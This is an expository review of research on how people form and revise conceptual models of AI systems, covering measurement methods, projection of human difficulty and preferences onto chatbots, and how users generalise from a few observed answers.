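# How People Form and Revise Conceptual Models of AI Systems

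## What a conceptual model of an AI system is and how it is measured

A conceptual model of an AI system is the set of beliefs a person holds about how the system behaves, including what it will do with a given request and where it will succeed or fail. A lawyer who lets a chat assistant summarise a contract but looks up the case law herself is acting on such a model. She expects good summaries and unreliable citations, though she has probably never put that expectation into words.

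People start with assumptions, often from dealing with other people or older software. They then generalise from the answers they have seen to predict answers they haven't. Over time they grow more certain, rightly or wrongly, and they may or may not change their minds when the system surprises them. People decide what to hand over to an AI system, and what to check, partly based on these beliefs. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023), people with a more accurate model of an AI are more likely to use it correctly.

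### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of the outside world in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. Philip Johnson-Laird built a theory of reasoning on this idea in 1983. *Understanding Is a Process* summarises his definition of these models as small-scale mental simulations of the world, and cites Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens for the point that people develop them by interacting with a system and drawing inferences about it.

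In 1983, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman reported what he had learned about people's models of machines from watching them do a variety of tasks. The models are incomplete, and people struggle to "run" them, or work out in their heads what the machine would do next. People forget details, especially about systems they haven't used for a while, and they confuse similar devices. They keep up superstitious habits that they know are unnecessary, because the habits take little effort. They also take extra physical steps to avoid some planning. Their models are simpler than the machines, but people keep them because they are useful enough.

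Norman made these observations some forty years ago, before chat assistants existed, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation, but some do seem to carry over. Hoefer (2025), in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, describes 18 people trying out a calendar that used a language model to turn spoken accounts of a day into entries. Based on experience with Zoom's automatic transcripts, one participant assumed they had to "speak like a computer", although the calendar could generally handle long, rambling stories. The participant had mixed up similar devices, as Norman had observed people doing.

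Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Most say "mental model" for what a user believes, and some of them, following Norman, reserve "conceptual model" for the accurate account that a designer or expert works out. *Subjective data models in bioinformatics* attributes the same distinction to Greca and Moreira, who write about science education. Others use "conceptual model" more broadly. In *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues (2022) refer to the conceptual models "of varying quality" that anyone forms of a robot. The definition above also uses this broader sense, so a conceptual model can be badly wrong.

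### Trust, reliance and technical knowledge

Trust is an attitude towards the system that includes both a judgement of how well it performs and a feeling about the intentions behind it. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking the system's answer instead of doing the work oneself. Two editors may agree on how often a tool misses spelling mistakes, yet the one who edits a newsletter lets it run unsupervised while the one who edits drug labels checks every line. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats poorly judged trust and reliance as possible results of a wrong model. But stakes and habits also affect reliance, so a study that counts only how often people accept an AI's advice reveals fairly little about what they believe.

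Knowing how engineers built a system is also different from knowing what it will do. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) separates functional understanding (what the system can do) from mechanistic understanding (how its parts and processes work). The extended abstract *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021) describes a word-game program with access to a database containing many facts about Paris, including that it is the capital of France and has the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and cafes. Anyone who had studied the design would have expected better hints for the word "Paris" than the ones the program gave, which were "city", "usa" and "plant".

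Technical people don't necessarily predict better, either. In Hoefer's calendar study, the computer science students were the most cautious users, and people with less experience of technology were more willing to experiment. The study used a convenience sample of 18 people, so this evidence is suggestive but weak. People in different roles also want different knowledge. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on the output in their daily work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures.

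*[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a conference workshop, cites contrary evidence that understanding a system's inner mechanism improved people's performance, learning and retention. Some of that work dates from the 1980s and 1990s and concerns simple devices and text editors. The findings plausibly differ because a user who knows how a simple device works can deduce what it will do, while nobody can deduce a neural network's answers from a description of its architecture.

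### A map from inputs to outcomes

In its simplest formal version, a conceptual model is a map. Let x be an input, such as a question typed into a chat assistant. Let c(x) be 1 if the system gets x right and 0 if it gets x wrong. The person's model is a second function, m(x), which is her guess at c(x) and also takes the value 1 or 0. The line between the inputs the system handles correctly and those it gets wrong is its error boundary, and m is her picture of where that line runs. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the two functions agree:

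accuracy = P( m(x) = c(x) )

The probability depends on the set of inputs used to calculate it. If someone believes that an assistant is always right, and it answers nine in ten of her questions correctly, her model is 90% accurate but predicts none of the errors. If she moves on to harder questions and the assistant gets half of them right, the same belief is 50% accurate.

A yes-or-no map can't represent a system that answers the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. The graded version replaces c(x) with q(x), the probability that the system succeeds on x, and m(x) with p(x), the person's estimate of that probability. One natural measure of the person's error is the average of (p(x) − q(x))², which is zero when every estimate is right. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* uses a graded model of people's perceptions. It applies item response theory, a statistical method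 from educational testing, to experiments in which people repeatedly judged answers from a human or AI teammate.

Both versions cover only success and failure. They leave out other beliefs a person may hold, such as beliefs about whether the system stores what she types or uses what she said an hour ago.

Certainty is how sure a person feels that a belief is right. It differs from p(x), the probability the person assigns to x. A programmer who has watched a tool fail on fifty of a hundred similar tasks puts its chance of success at 0.5 and is sure of that estimate. A newcomer who knows nothing about the tool may also say 0.5, but two or three examples could move his estimate to 0.8. Certainty also differs from accuracy, since people can be very sure of something false.

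A flexible conceptual model predicts well even in situations unlike those it came from, and it changes when the evidence does. A model can be accurate without being flexible. For example, an accountant who has memorized which ten spreadsheet formulas an AI assistant gets wrong has an accurate model of those ten, but no basis for predicting how it will handle others.

Most people acquire their models through unstructured experience, meaning that they use or observe a system without anyone choosing which cases they see, in what order, or with what feedback. Booth and colleagues note that people form conceptual models of robots just by watching or interacting with them, "with or without conscious thought", and that seeing a robot perform well or poorly biases a person's idea of its competence. That evidence concerns robots, but everyday use of a chat assistant leaves at least as much to chance,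 because each user sees answers only to the questions she happened to ask.

### The word-guessing study

Gero and colleagues studied players of Passcode, a cooperative game in which one player gives one-word hints about a secret word and the other tries to guess it. WordBot, a neural network trained on word associations and on the game itself, gave the hints. The researchers first worked out an accurate description of WordBot from its design and from an analysis of games it had played, and divided it into three components.

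Global behaviour is how the program acts on a large scale. WordBot carried nothing over from earlier rounds, rarely adjusted its hints after a wrong guess, and had no strategy for the order of hints. Knowledge distribution is how well the program handles different topics. WordBot had no information about pop culture, and 35% of its hints about places and 11% of its hints about food were bad. Local behaviour concerns single outputs. For instance, WordBot gave synonyms 29% of the time and antonyms 11%, and took several senses of a word into account.

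In the first study, 11 people from IBM thought out loud while playing, alone or in pairs, five games as hint-giver and five as guesser. The researchers coded 100 remarks. The largest group, 18, expressed confusion, distress or mistrust at an unexpected move. Another 16 were about patterns in the hints, 14 about the extent of the program's knowledge, and 12 about its memory or the weight it gave to successive hints. The researchers used these remarks to write the questions for a survey.

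In the second study, 89 online workers took that survey. They played only as guessers, with up to five guesses per word. Each played five or ten rounds, with words from one of two balanced lists. The researchers split the players into two groups at the median number of wins. Higher survey ratings mean a stronger belief that the statement is true of WordBot.

| Belief about WordBot | What WordBot did | Winners | Losers | p-value |
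|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts hints to guesses | Rarely | 3.9 | 4.6 | .02 |
| Remembers past games | No | 3.6 | 4.4 | .01 |
| Knows pop culture | No | 3.7 | 4.3 | .16 |
| Knows geography | Poorly | 4.2 | 4.8 | .09 |
| Knows food and cooking | Fairly well | 4.4 | 4.8 | .26 |
| Gives many synonyms | 29% of the time | 5.0 | 5.1 | .62 |
| Gives many antonyms | 11% of the time | 3.5 | 4.6 | .01 |

Players who won more had more accurate models, mainly of global behaviour, where losers overestimated the program. The two groups did not differ significantly on topics. Playing ten games instead of five made no significant difference to any answer.

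Even the winners had a limited understanding of WordBot. On the two questions about its global behaviour, they tended to be unsure or only to suspect the truth. The losers also gave the higher rating on all seven questions, so part of the winners' advantage may be a generally lower opinion of WordBot rather than precise insight into it. The study doesn't establish whether an accurate model helps people win or winning gives them clearer evidence about the program. Familiarity with word games, coding or machine learning did not predict who won, which makes background knowledge a less likely explanation. Five extra rounds is also little experience, so the study can't rule out that many more would help, but it is evidence against the assumption that people learn the truth simply by playing.

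### Ways of measuring a model

Researchers can't observe a conceptual model directly, so they infer it from what people say or do.

Interviews are good at revealing beliefs that the researcher never thought to ask about, but they work less well when people don't know their own habits. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people had donated from their chat histories, and found that people were often unaware of how they used the assistant as an all-knowing authority on personal questions. This finding concerns people's knowledge of their own behaviour rather than of the system, but an interviewer who asks "when do you believe it?" relies on that self-knowledge. Timing is also a problem, because asking questions during use interrupts it, while asking afterwards captures only the model the person ended up with.

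Thinking aloud records beliefs as people use them, as in the first WordBot study. Villareale and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, object that mental models are often unconscious, so people can describe only part of them. The method may also change the beliefs it records. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, warn that experimental procedures tacitly make users explain the system to themselves, and talking through every move involves a lot of explaining.

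Prediction tests come closest to the formal definition. The researcher shows people inputs they haven't seen the system handle, asks them what the system will do, and compares their predictions with what it does. The score depends on which cases the researcher picks, and it doesn't capture people's reasons. Two users may both expect an assistant to fail on a long question about Roman law, one because of the length and the other because of the topic. They would then make different predictions about a short question on Roman law. Mueller and colleagues see promise in combining prediction tests with follow-up interviews, which would reveal this difference.

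Researchers can also infer people's models from how they use a system. Villareale and Zhu watched people play *Hey Robot*, a party game in which players try to make a smart speaker say a given word without saying it themselves. For "flying", players asked how a bird travels. After some failures, they began to suspect that the speaker was responding to keywords, and for "Jurassic Park" they asked which film Richard Attenborough was in during the '90s. The change in their questions shows that their model changed, without their having to describe it. But behaviour also reflects skill, goals and caution. When stakes are high, people stick to what they know is safe, so their behaviour reveals little about what else they believe. Some researchers also treat good performance as a sign of an accurate model, which means they can't test whether the two are related. Gero and colleagues could test this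 because they measured beliefs separately.

Researchers haven't settled on one way to measure people's conceptual models of AI systems. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 studies that tried to elicit these models. Some studies tested how well people understood a particular system, while others examined folk theories about a whole class of systems. Researchers chose methods based more on the type of system and the customs of their research community than on a theory of what a mental model is, particularly in work on explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assist vehicles. In other studies, people draw the system or sort cards. Two papers that both report "more accurate mental models" may therefore have measured different things, and any disagreement between them may be due to their methods.

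### Why language models are hard to model

A page of notes could describe WordBot, which did only one thing, but a language model accepts anything a person can type. Liao and Vaughan point out that even its makers cannot fully anticipate its capabilities before observing it on particular inputs. No one can list all the x's in the map, so any test of a user's accuracy covers only a small part of what she might ask.

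The same prompt can also produce different responses, and a slight rewording can change how the system interprets the request. One observation is therefore weak evidence about q(x). A correct answer could come from a system that always succeeds or from one that succeeds six times in ten.

Uneven ability is probably the worst of these difficulties for anyone who learns from examples. In *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) call it "jagged intelligence", meaning superhuman performance on some tasks and brittle failures on others. They argue that the models people already have, from using predictable machines and working with other people, consistently misdescribe such systems. It is unsafe to infer from one correct multiplication that the system will get the next one right, as people can with a calculator, or from its skill at hard problems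 that it can solve easy ones, as people usually can with a colleague.

Language models also change, often without any public description of what is different, so q(x) changes while the user's p(x) stays the same. The people who build products on these models can't supply the missing description. Norman's designer had a complete description of the machine and only had to explain it to the user. Hoefer argues that such a description becomes much more difficult or even impossible to produce once part of a system consists of varying output from a language model.

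Mistaken beliefs about an AI system do more harm when the system acts on a person's behalf. A .gitignore file lists the files that a programmer's version-control software should ignore. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues describe a user who believes that a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files by itself, cannot read any of the listed files. If it can, the user may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

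## How people use what they know of humans to predict AI

People base their first expectations of an AI system on what they know of older software and, above all, of other people. Psychologists call this analogical transfer.

### Reasoning by analogy

In an analogy, people use a familiar case (the base) to draw inferences about an unfamiliar one (the target). Booth and colleagues describe three steps: the person finds a candidate base, maps its parts and relations onto corresponding ones in the target, and evaluates the resulting inferences. For example, a user might take as her base a knowledgeable colleague, who usually understands a tax rule when he explains it clearly. She matches the assistant's text to the colleague's speech and infers that if the assistant has explained the rule clearly, it can also apply it. To evaluate that inference, she would have to give the assistant a tricky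 case and check the result.

Any of these steps can fail. Booth and colleagues note that people are bad at recalling useful bases from memory, so they may settle on the one that looks or sounds most like the target. In their example, a delivery robot has wheels that let it move in any direction, but passers-by expect it to move like a car because it resembles one. The mapping fails when a relation that holds in the base doesn't hold in the target, such as the link between solving hard problems and solving easy ones. Comparing the two cases side by side makes such mismatches easier to see, but people rarely do this unprompted. The evaluation often fails because people skip it or explain a bad result in terms of the base. For example, a user may keep the analogy between an AI and a colleague by blaming the AI's wrong answer on carelessness, as she would a colleague's.

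The experiments behind this theory mostly concern students learning things like mathematics or negotiation, so its application to AI is an extrapolation.

### Why the base is usually a human

Because chatbots converse, humans are the obvious basis for predicting what they will do. People ordinarily find out what others know and intend by talking to them. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, a popular article on the psychology of AI, argues that a chatbot invites the same routine of asking, hearing an answer and adjusting one's expectations. The article also describes an experiment in which people made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with a verbal explanation, or when they could ask for one. This shows that conversational features increase people's reliance on an AI, but not that the participants based their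 expectations on humans. Users also form expectations of an AI by comparing it with other AI systems, and presumably do so more as they try more of them.

The best-known account of when people attribute human traits to other things, *On Seeing Human* (2007), predates chat assistants. In it, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to fit. People know themselves and other humans better than anything else, so they start from that knowledge and correct it only if they have an alternative. The second is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, which is strongest when something matters to a person and behaves unpredictably. The third is the need for company, which makes lonely people more likely to see human traits in a pet or a gadget.

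All three apply to chat assistants, which write in the first person, are hard to predict, and are available at any hour. But attributing a mind to a system is different from predicting its behavior as if it were a person. A user may be sure that an assistant feels nothing and still expect it to find long division harder than addition. This second habit, called human projection, directly affects whether her predictions are right.

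### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, formalise human projection in two parts. The first, which they call the ability model, describes how people judge one another. In this model, each person has a single level of ability θ in a domain such as mathematics, and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task was hard, and that failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task was easy.

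Suppose, for example, that strong pupils solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 10%. A teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the pupil fails an easy problem, the probability that he is strong drops from 50% to 9%, because weak pupils fail such problems ten times as often. If he fails a hard problem, it drops only to 31%. Solving an easy problem raises it to 55%, and solving a hard one raises it to 86%.

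For people this is sound reasoning, and standardised tests rely on models of the same kind. The trouble comes from the second part, projection. Write δ_H for how hard a task is for people and δ_A for how hard it is for the AI. The person judges the AI as if the task's difficulty were

perceived difficulty = λ·δ_H + (1 − λ)·δ_A

where λ, the degree of projection, lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 she sees the AI's difficulties as they are, and at λ = 1 she goes by human difficulty alone. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula from a person who starts with human difficulty and adjusts it in the light of noisy evidence about the AI. The noisier the evidence, the higher λ is. So projection needn't be foolish, since someone who knows little about a system has to start somewhere. But it spoils the teacher's inference whenever the AI's hard tasks are not people's hard tasks. An AI that fails an easy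 sum may fail a fifth of everything, easy or hard, and still beat most people overall.

### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux wanted tasks whose difficulty for people was unrelated to the AI's performance. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and failed about as often on the easiest questions as on the hardest. Human difficulty was therefore useless for predicting ChatGPT's mistakes, so the researchers could see whether people relied on it anyway.

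In the experiment, 222 participants predicted whether a randomly chosen person had answered a question correctly, and 911 predicted whether ChatGPT had. For each percentage-point increase in a question's difficulty for humans, predicted success fell by about 0.66 points for humans and 0.32 for ChatGPT. Participants overestimated ChatGPT on the easiest questions, giving it roughly a 90% chance of success, and underestimated it on the hardest, giving it roughly 65%. Its actual success rate was around 80% at all difficulty levels.

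The slope for ChatGPT is half as steep. This may be because participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than people are, and difficulty should matter less to a very able solver. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, the slope for humans was 0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT. The shallower slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people only partly project from humans to ChatGPT.

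The researchers then showed each participant one result, a success or a failure on an easy or a hard question, and asked for a new prediction about a different question. Beliefs about ChatGPT rose more after a success if the question was hard for people, and fell more after a failure if it was easy. According to the regression estimates, a success on one of the hardest questions raised beliefs about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest, while a failure on an easy question lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. This experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that one impressive answer builds an AI's reputation than to the familiar idea that one silly mistake ruins it.

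The design may exaggerate projection somewhat. Participants tried each question themselves before predicting, so its difficulty was fresh in their minds.

### Why feedback may leave the model in place

Such errors may persist even after people have seen many results. Dreyfuss and Raux explain why, using an idea from economics called Berk-Nash equilibrium. A person is in such an equilibrium when her decisions are the best ones given what she believes and, of all the beliefs her model allows, hers best fits the results of those decisions. If her model excludes the truth, that belief is wrong, and further results won't change it.

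Figures from their delegation experiment illustrate this. People solved 78% of its easy problems and 23% of its hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. If a manager who projects fully saw the AI far outperform people on hard problems, she would conclude that it had more ability. She would expect more ability to mean better results on everything, so she would give it the easy problems too. When it did worse on those than she expected, she would lower her estimate of its ability, but that single number would have to account for both sets of results. With the logistic curve that educational testers often use, the best compromise is an ability at which the AI would solve about 90% of easy problems and 42% of hard ones. Both figures are wrong, but they are higher than the human ones, so she would keep using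 the AI for everything. More rounds wouldn't change her policy, because the same results would lead her to the same estimate.

If the AI were weaker, the same reasoning would lead her not to use it at all. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that for someone who projects fully, splitting the work between people and AI is never an equilibrium, even when it is the best policy.

The real participants each made 60 choices, 30 for each kind of problem, delegating a problem to a person or to the AI and then seeing whether their pick succeeded. They then decided who should solve a final batch of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% handed both kinds of problem to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best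 split was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

These results support the direction the theory predicts but not its extreme form. Even with Morgan, more than half the participants chose the split that someone who projected fully could never settle on. Presumably they noticed that the AI did no better on easy problems than on hard ones and stopped assuming it would.

The samples are also small. The black-box presentation also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in full adoption remained after the researchers controlled for this. In an earlier sample of 309 people, full adoption was again lower with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which problems humans find hard, so they told later participants whether each problem was at "grade school" or "high school"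 level.

### Errors no person would make

People also project onto AI their own sense of which things are alike. Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, matches each question to the closest one in its library and returns an answer that humans have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real failures in which two users had asked the same thing in different words. The two answers in each pair were equally useless, but one misunderstanding was more like one a person might make. For instance, when users asked for the best brand of car seat, one answer explained where in the car to install the seat and another discussed brands of baby food.

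The researchers showed 905 current and expectant parents three good answers followed by two failures. One group saw the more reasonable failures and the other saw the less reasonable ones. Parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more in the second group. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) had used the chatbot, but this difference is fragile because the counts are so small.

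Both groups judged the same chatbot, so their differing estimates of its accuracy couldn't both be right. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the absurd failures were no more informative than the others, and that users find most of Dewey's answers very useful. A parent might reply that a system that confuses car seats with baby food probably makes more mistakes of other kinds too, but testing this would require comparing several chatbots, and the data cover only one.

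### Whether human difficulty predicts the failures of 2026 models

Projection does less harm when the questions people find hard are also hard for the AI. In school mathematics, what was hard for ChatGPT 3.5 was unrelated to what was hard for people. For 2026 models, the two are positively correlated in several fields, but too weakly to predict individual answers well.

*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) reports that, in a set of 200 Dutch word puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.3% of the puzzles that all three human solvers got right and 72.5% of those that all three got wrong. Someone who used human difficulty to predict the model's results would correctly expect it to do worse on the second group, but would wrongly expect it to fail most of them.

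*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models with children on six cognitive tasks. Tasks that were harder for the children tended to be harder for the models, and this pattern was stronger in the larger and better models. But within a task, how hard a question was for the children correlated only weakly with how hard it was for the models. The children were relatively better than the models at addition and worse at fractions. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark pupils' short answers, found no reliable relation between disagreement among human markers and the models' performance. Markers may disagree because the marking scheme is vague, though, which weakens this as evidence about difficulty.

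Human difficulty predicts AI difficulty least well for tasks that people find easy. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer, 76.3% of the tasks that take people more than two hours were also hard for the agents. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard. On the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people scored 96.1% and the best model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

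Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, assembled 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants. When required to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the top five models succeeded on an average of only 85.8% of families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. These figures don't show how often models fail at ordinary easy requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try.

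If people find a task hard, that is therefore some evidence that a current AI will struggle with it, but tasks people find easy are not reliably safe to hand over, especially if they involve images or must be done correctly every time. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, partly because someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid these errors but might learn more slowly.

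### Projecting preferences

Many requests have no right answer. Someone who asks an assistant how much of her savings to risk needs to know how much risk it tends to recommend, as well as how capable it is.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested people's beliefs about AI choices in January 2025. Three hundred people in the United States first made nine economic choices for real money, such as how many tokens to bet or to give to a stranger. They then predicted what a chatbot would choose, on average, if someone told it to make the same decisions for the person using it. They earned a bonus if their predictions were close to what GPT-4o had chosen.

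The researchers measured projection with an index. Let X be the participants' average choice, Y the average choice of GPT-4o, and P the average prediction:

index = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

The index is 1 if the prediction matches GPT-4o's choice, 0 if it matches the human choice, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the nine problems, so predictions were roughly four to twelve times closer to the human choices than to the model's. The table shows five of the problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

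| Problem | Human choice | Prediction | GPT-4o's choice | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet some of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.154 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.204 |
| The same, but the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.105 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.130 |
| Guess two-thirds of everyone's average guess | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.078 |

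The first row shows a weakness of the index. Participants thought the chatbot would bet slightly more than they did, but GPT-4o bet far less. Their adjustment in the wrong direction still raised the index above zero because the formula counts only distances.

Participants also projected their own tastes onto the chatbot. Those who gave away ten more tokens than average tended to predict that the chatbot would give away three or four more than other participants predicted. Generous participants also predicted more generosity in a problem they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't simply repeating their earlier answers. Heavy users of AI didn't clearly project less, and experience with AI didn't make predictions more accurate. In September 2025, 300 new participants who predicted other people's choices instead projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions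 were much closer to the truth.

GPT-4o is an old model, and people's predictions matched some smaller models of the time better, so the index may be quite different for current systems. People's tendency to project their own tastes onto AI will probably last longer. If people with different tastes each expect one system to share theirs, most of them must be wrong, unless the system adapts to each person.

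In the theoretical model of He and colleagues, both kinds of projection lead people to hand over too many decisions, and a better-aligned AI can leave them worse off. Suppose a woman's own quick guess is typically off by 10, and she perceives only half of the AI's deviation from what she would want. An AI that is off by 22 seems to her to be off by 11, so she keeps the decision. An improved AI that is off by 18 seems to be off by 9, so she hands the decision over and gets a worse result than her own guess would have given.

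### Whether human-like language is to blame

The Morgan experiment suggests that a human-like presentation encourages projection. Critics of writing about AI make the broader claim that describing these systems in human terms misleads the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 participants. Four groups read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in wording that either did or didn't attribute human traits to the systems. Depending on the version, participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect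 on society.

The wording made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and so can provide evidence that an effect is absent. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other. Participants could change their minds, though. A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and came away with a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

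Both results can hold because the two experiments varied different things. Hou and colleagues changed how a text described AI, which they distinguish from designing a system to act human. In the other experiment, Morgan had a name and seemed to type, and participants worked with it for 60 rounds. The experiments also measured different outcomes. Hou and colleagues measured only opinions on questions such as whether AI will replace teachers, which may stay the same even when a person's idea of which sums AI will get wrong changes.

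Readers also need another way to think about AI once the human-like words are gone. According to Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, people correct assumptions based on their knowledge of humans only if they have an alternative, and rewording a sentence doesn't give them one. Most readers have presumably already seen many human-like descriptions of AI. The "black box" label at least warned participants against assuming that the AI would behave like a person.

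The evidence for projection is strong, since it appeared in the studies of ChatGPT and GPT-4o without any special effort to make the AI seem human. The evidence that presentation changes projection is weaker and comes mainly from the two samples in the delegation experiment. The wording experiment doesn't refute that evidence, but it makes it unlikely that reading a few edited news articles in one sitting would change people's views much. Hou and colleagues leave open whether years of exposure to such language would have a larger effect.

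## How people generalise from a few observed answers

Assumptions borrowed from other people and older software matter most before a person has seen the system answer anything. After that, the person can judge by its answers, but these cover only a small part of what they might ask. A bookkeeper who has watched an assistant sort twenty receipts correctly has only those results to help her decide whether to trust it with the payroll.

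### The human generalisation function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this step a formal definition. Let f be a language model, x′ a question that a person has seen it answer, and x some other question. The human generalisation function is

b(x | x′, f)

This is the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that f will answer x correctly, given what it did with x′. If b(x | f) is what she believed beforehand, the effect of seeing the answer is

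Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

To measure how people generalise from one answer to another, the researchers asked online respondents how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Respondents then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions, which produced 18,972 judgements. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and business to logic puzzles.

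In a pilot survey with randomly paired questions, most pairs didn't change people's beliefs, which is why Vafa and colleagues call the function "sparse". Seeing a right answer about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to affect what people expect of the model's arithmetic. With random pairs, most responses in the full survey would have shown no change. So over seven stages, the researchers trained a program on the responses so far and used it to pick pairs that were more likely to change someone's mind. The final data therefore over-represent pairs of questions that people see as related.

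The researchers then tried to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. They measured each method by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a random pair that changed beliefs than to a random pair that didn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. A baseline that used only whether the model had answered x′ correctly scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 0.81 after training on the text of the questions and people's responses.

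People generalise in a regular way, and they group questions more finely than subject labels do. However, the test used the majority response of at least eight people to each pair, and any one person would presumably be harder to predict.

Wrong answers change people's beliefs more often than right ones do. When the researchers used BERT to predict responses to 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted probability that a person's belief would change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. In one of their examples, which fits the ability model, a right answer to a basic question about colour has little effect on how well people expect a system to answer chemistry questions, but a wrong answer makes them doubt that it can. Prior expectations may also contribute, since people who already expect a right answer have little to revise when they get one.

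The regularity sometimes misleads people. Llama-2 70B, a language model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a plain arithmetic problem wrong. It also correctly tracked who was playing where in a football match but failed an almost identically worded puzzle. In both cases, respondents who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

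### When a better system gives worse results

People's beliefs about a system affect what they use it for, so a system can improve on every question and still give its users a larger share of wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems. System A answers all arithmetic questions correctly but no others. System B answers all arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable calculus.

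Suppose a user works out that one AI system, A, can do only arithmetic, and uses it only for that. She then sees another system, B, solve some arithmetic problems and some hard calculus problems. She concludes that B is good at mathematics and gives it ten questions of each kind.

| System | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | Not asked | Not asked | 100% |
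| B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 67% |

B still gave her twenty right answers and A only ten. If she can spot and discard B's wrong answers, B is more useful. If a wrong answer harms her as much as a right one helps, the two systems are equally useful, because 20 − 10 = 10. A is more useful only if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

The cost of a mistake also determines how sure she should be before using a system at all. If a right answer gains her 1 and a wrong one loses her α, using it pays when her belief that it will be right is at least

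α / (1 + α)

With α = 1 this threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%.

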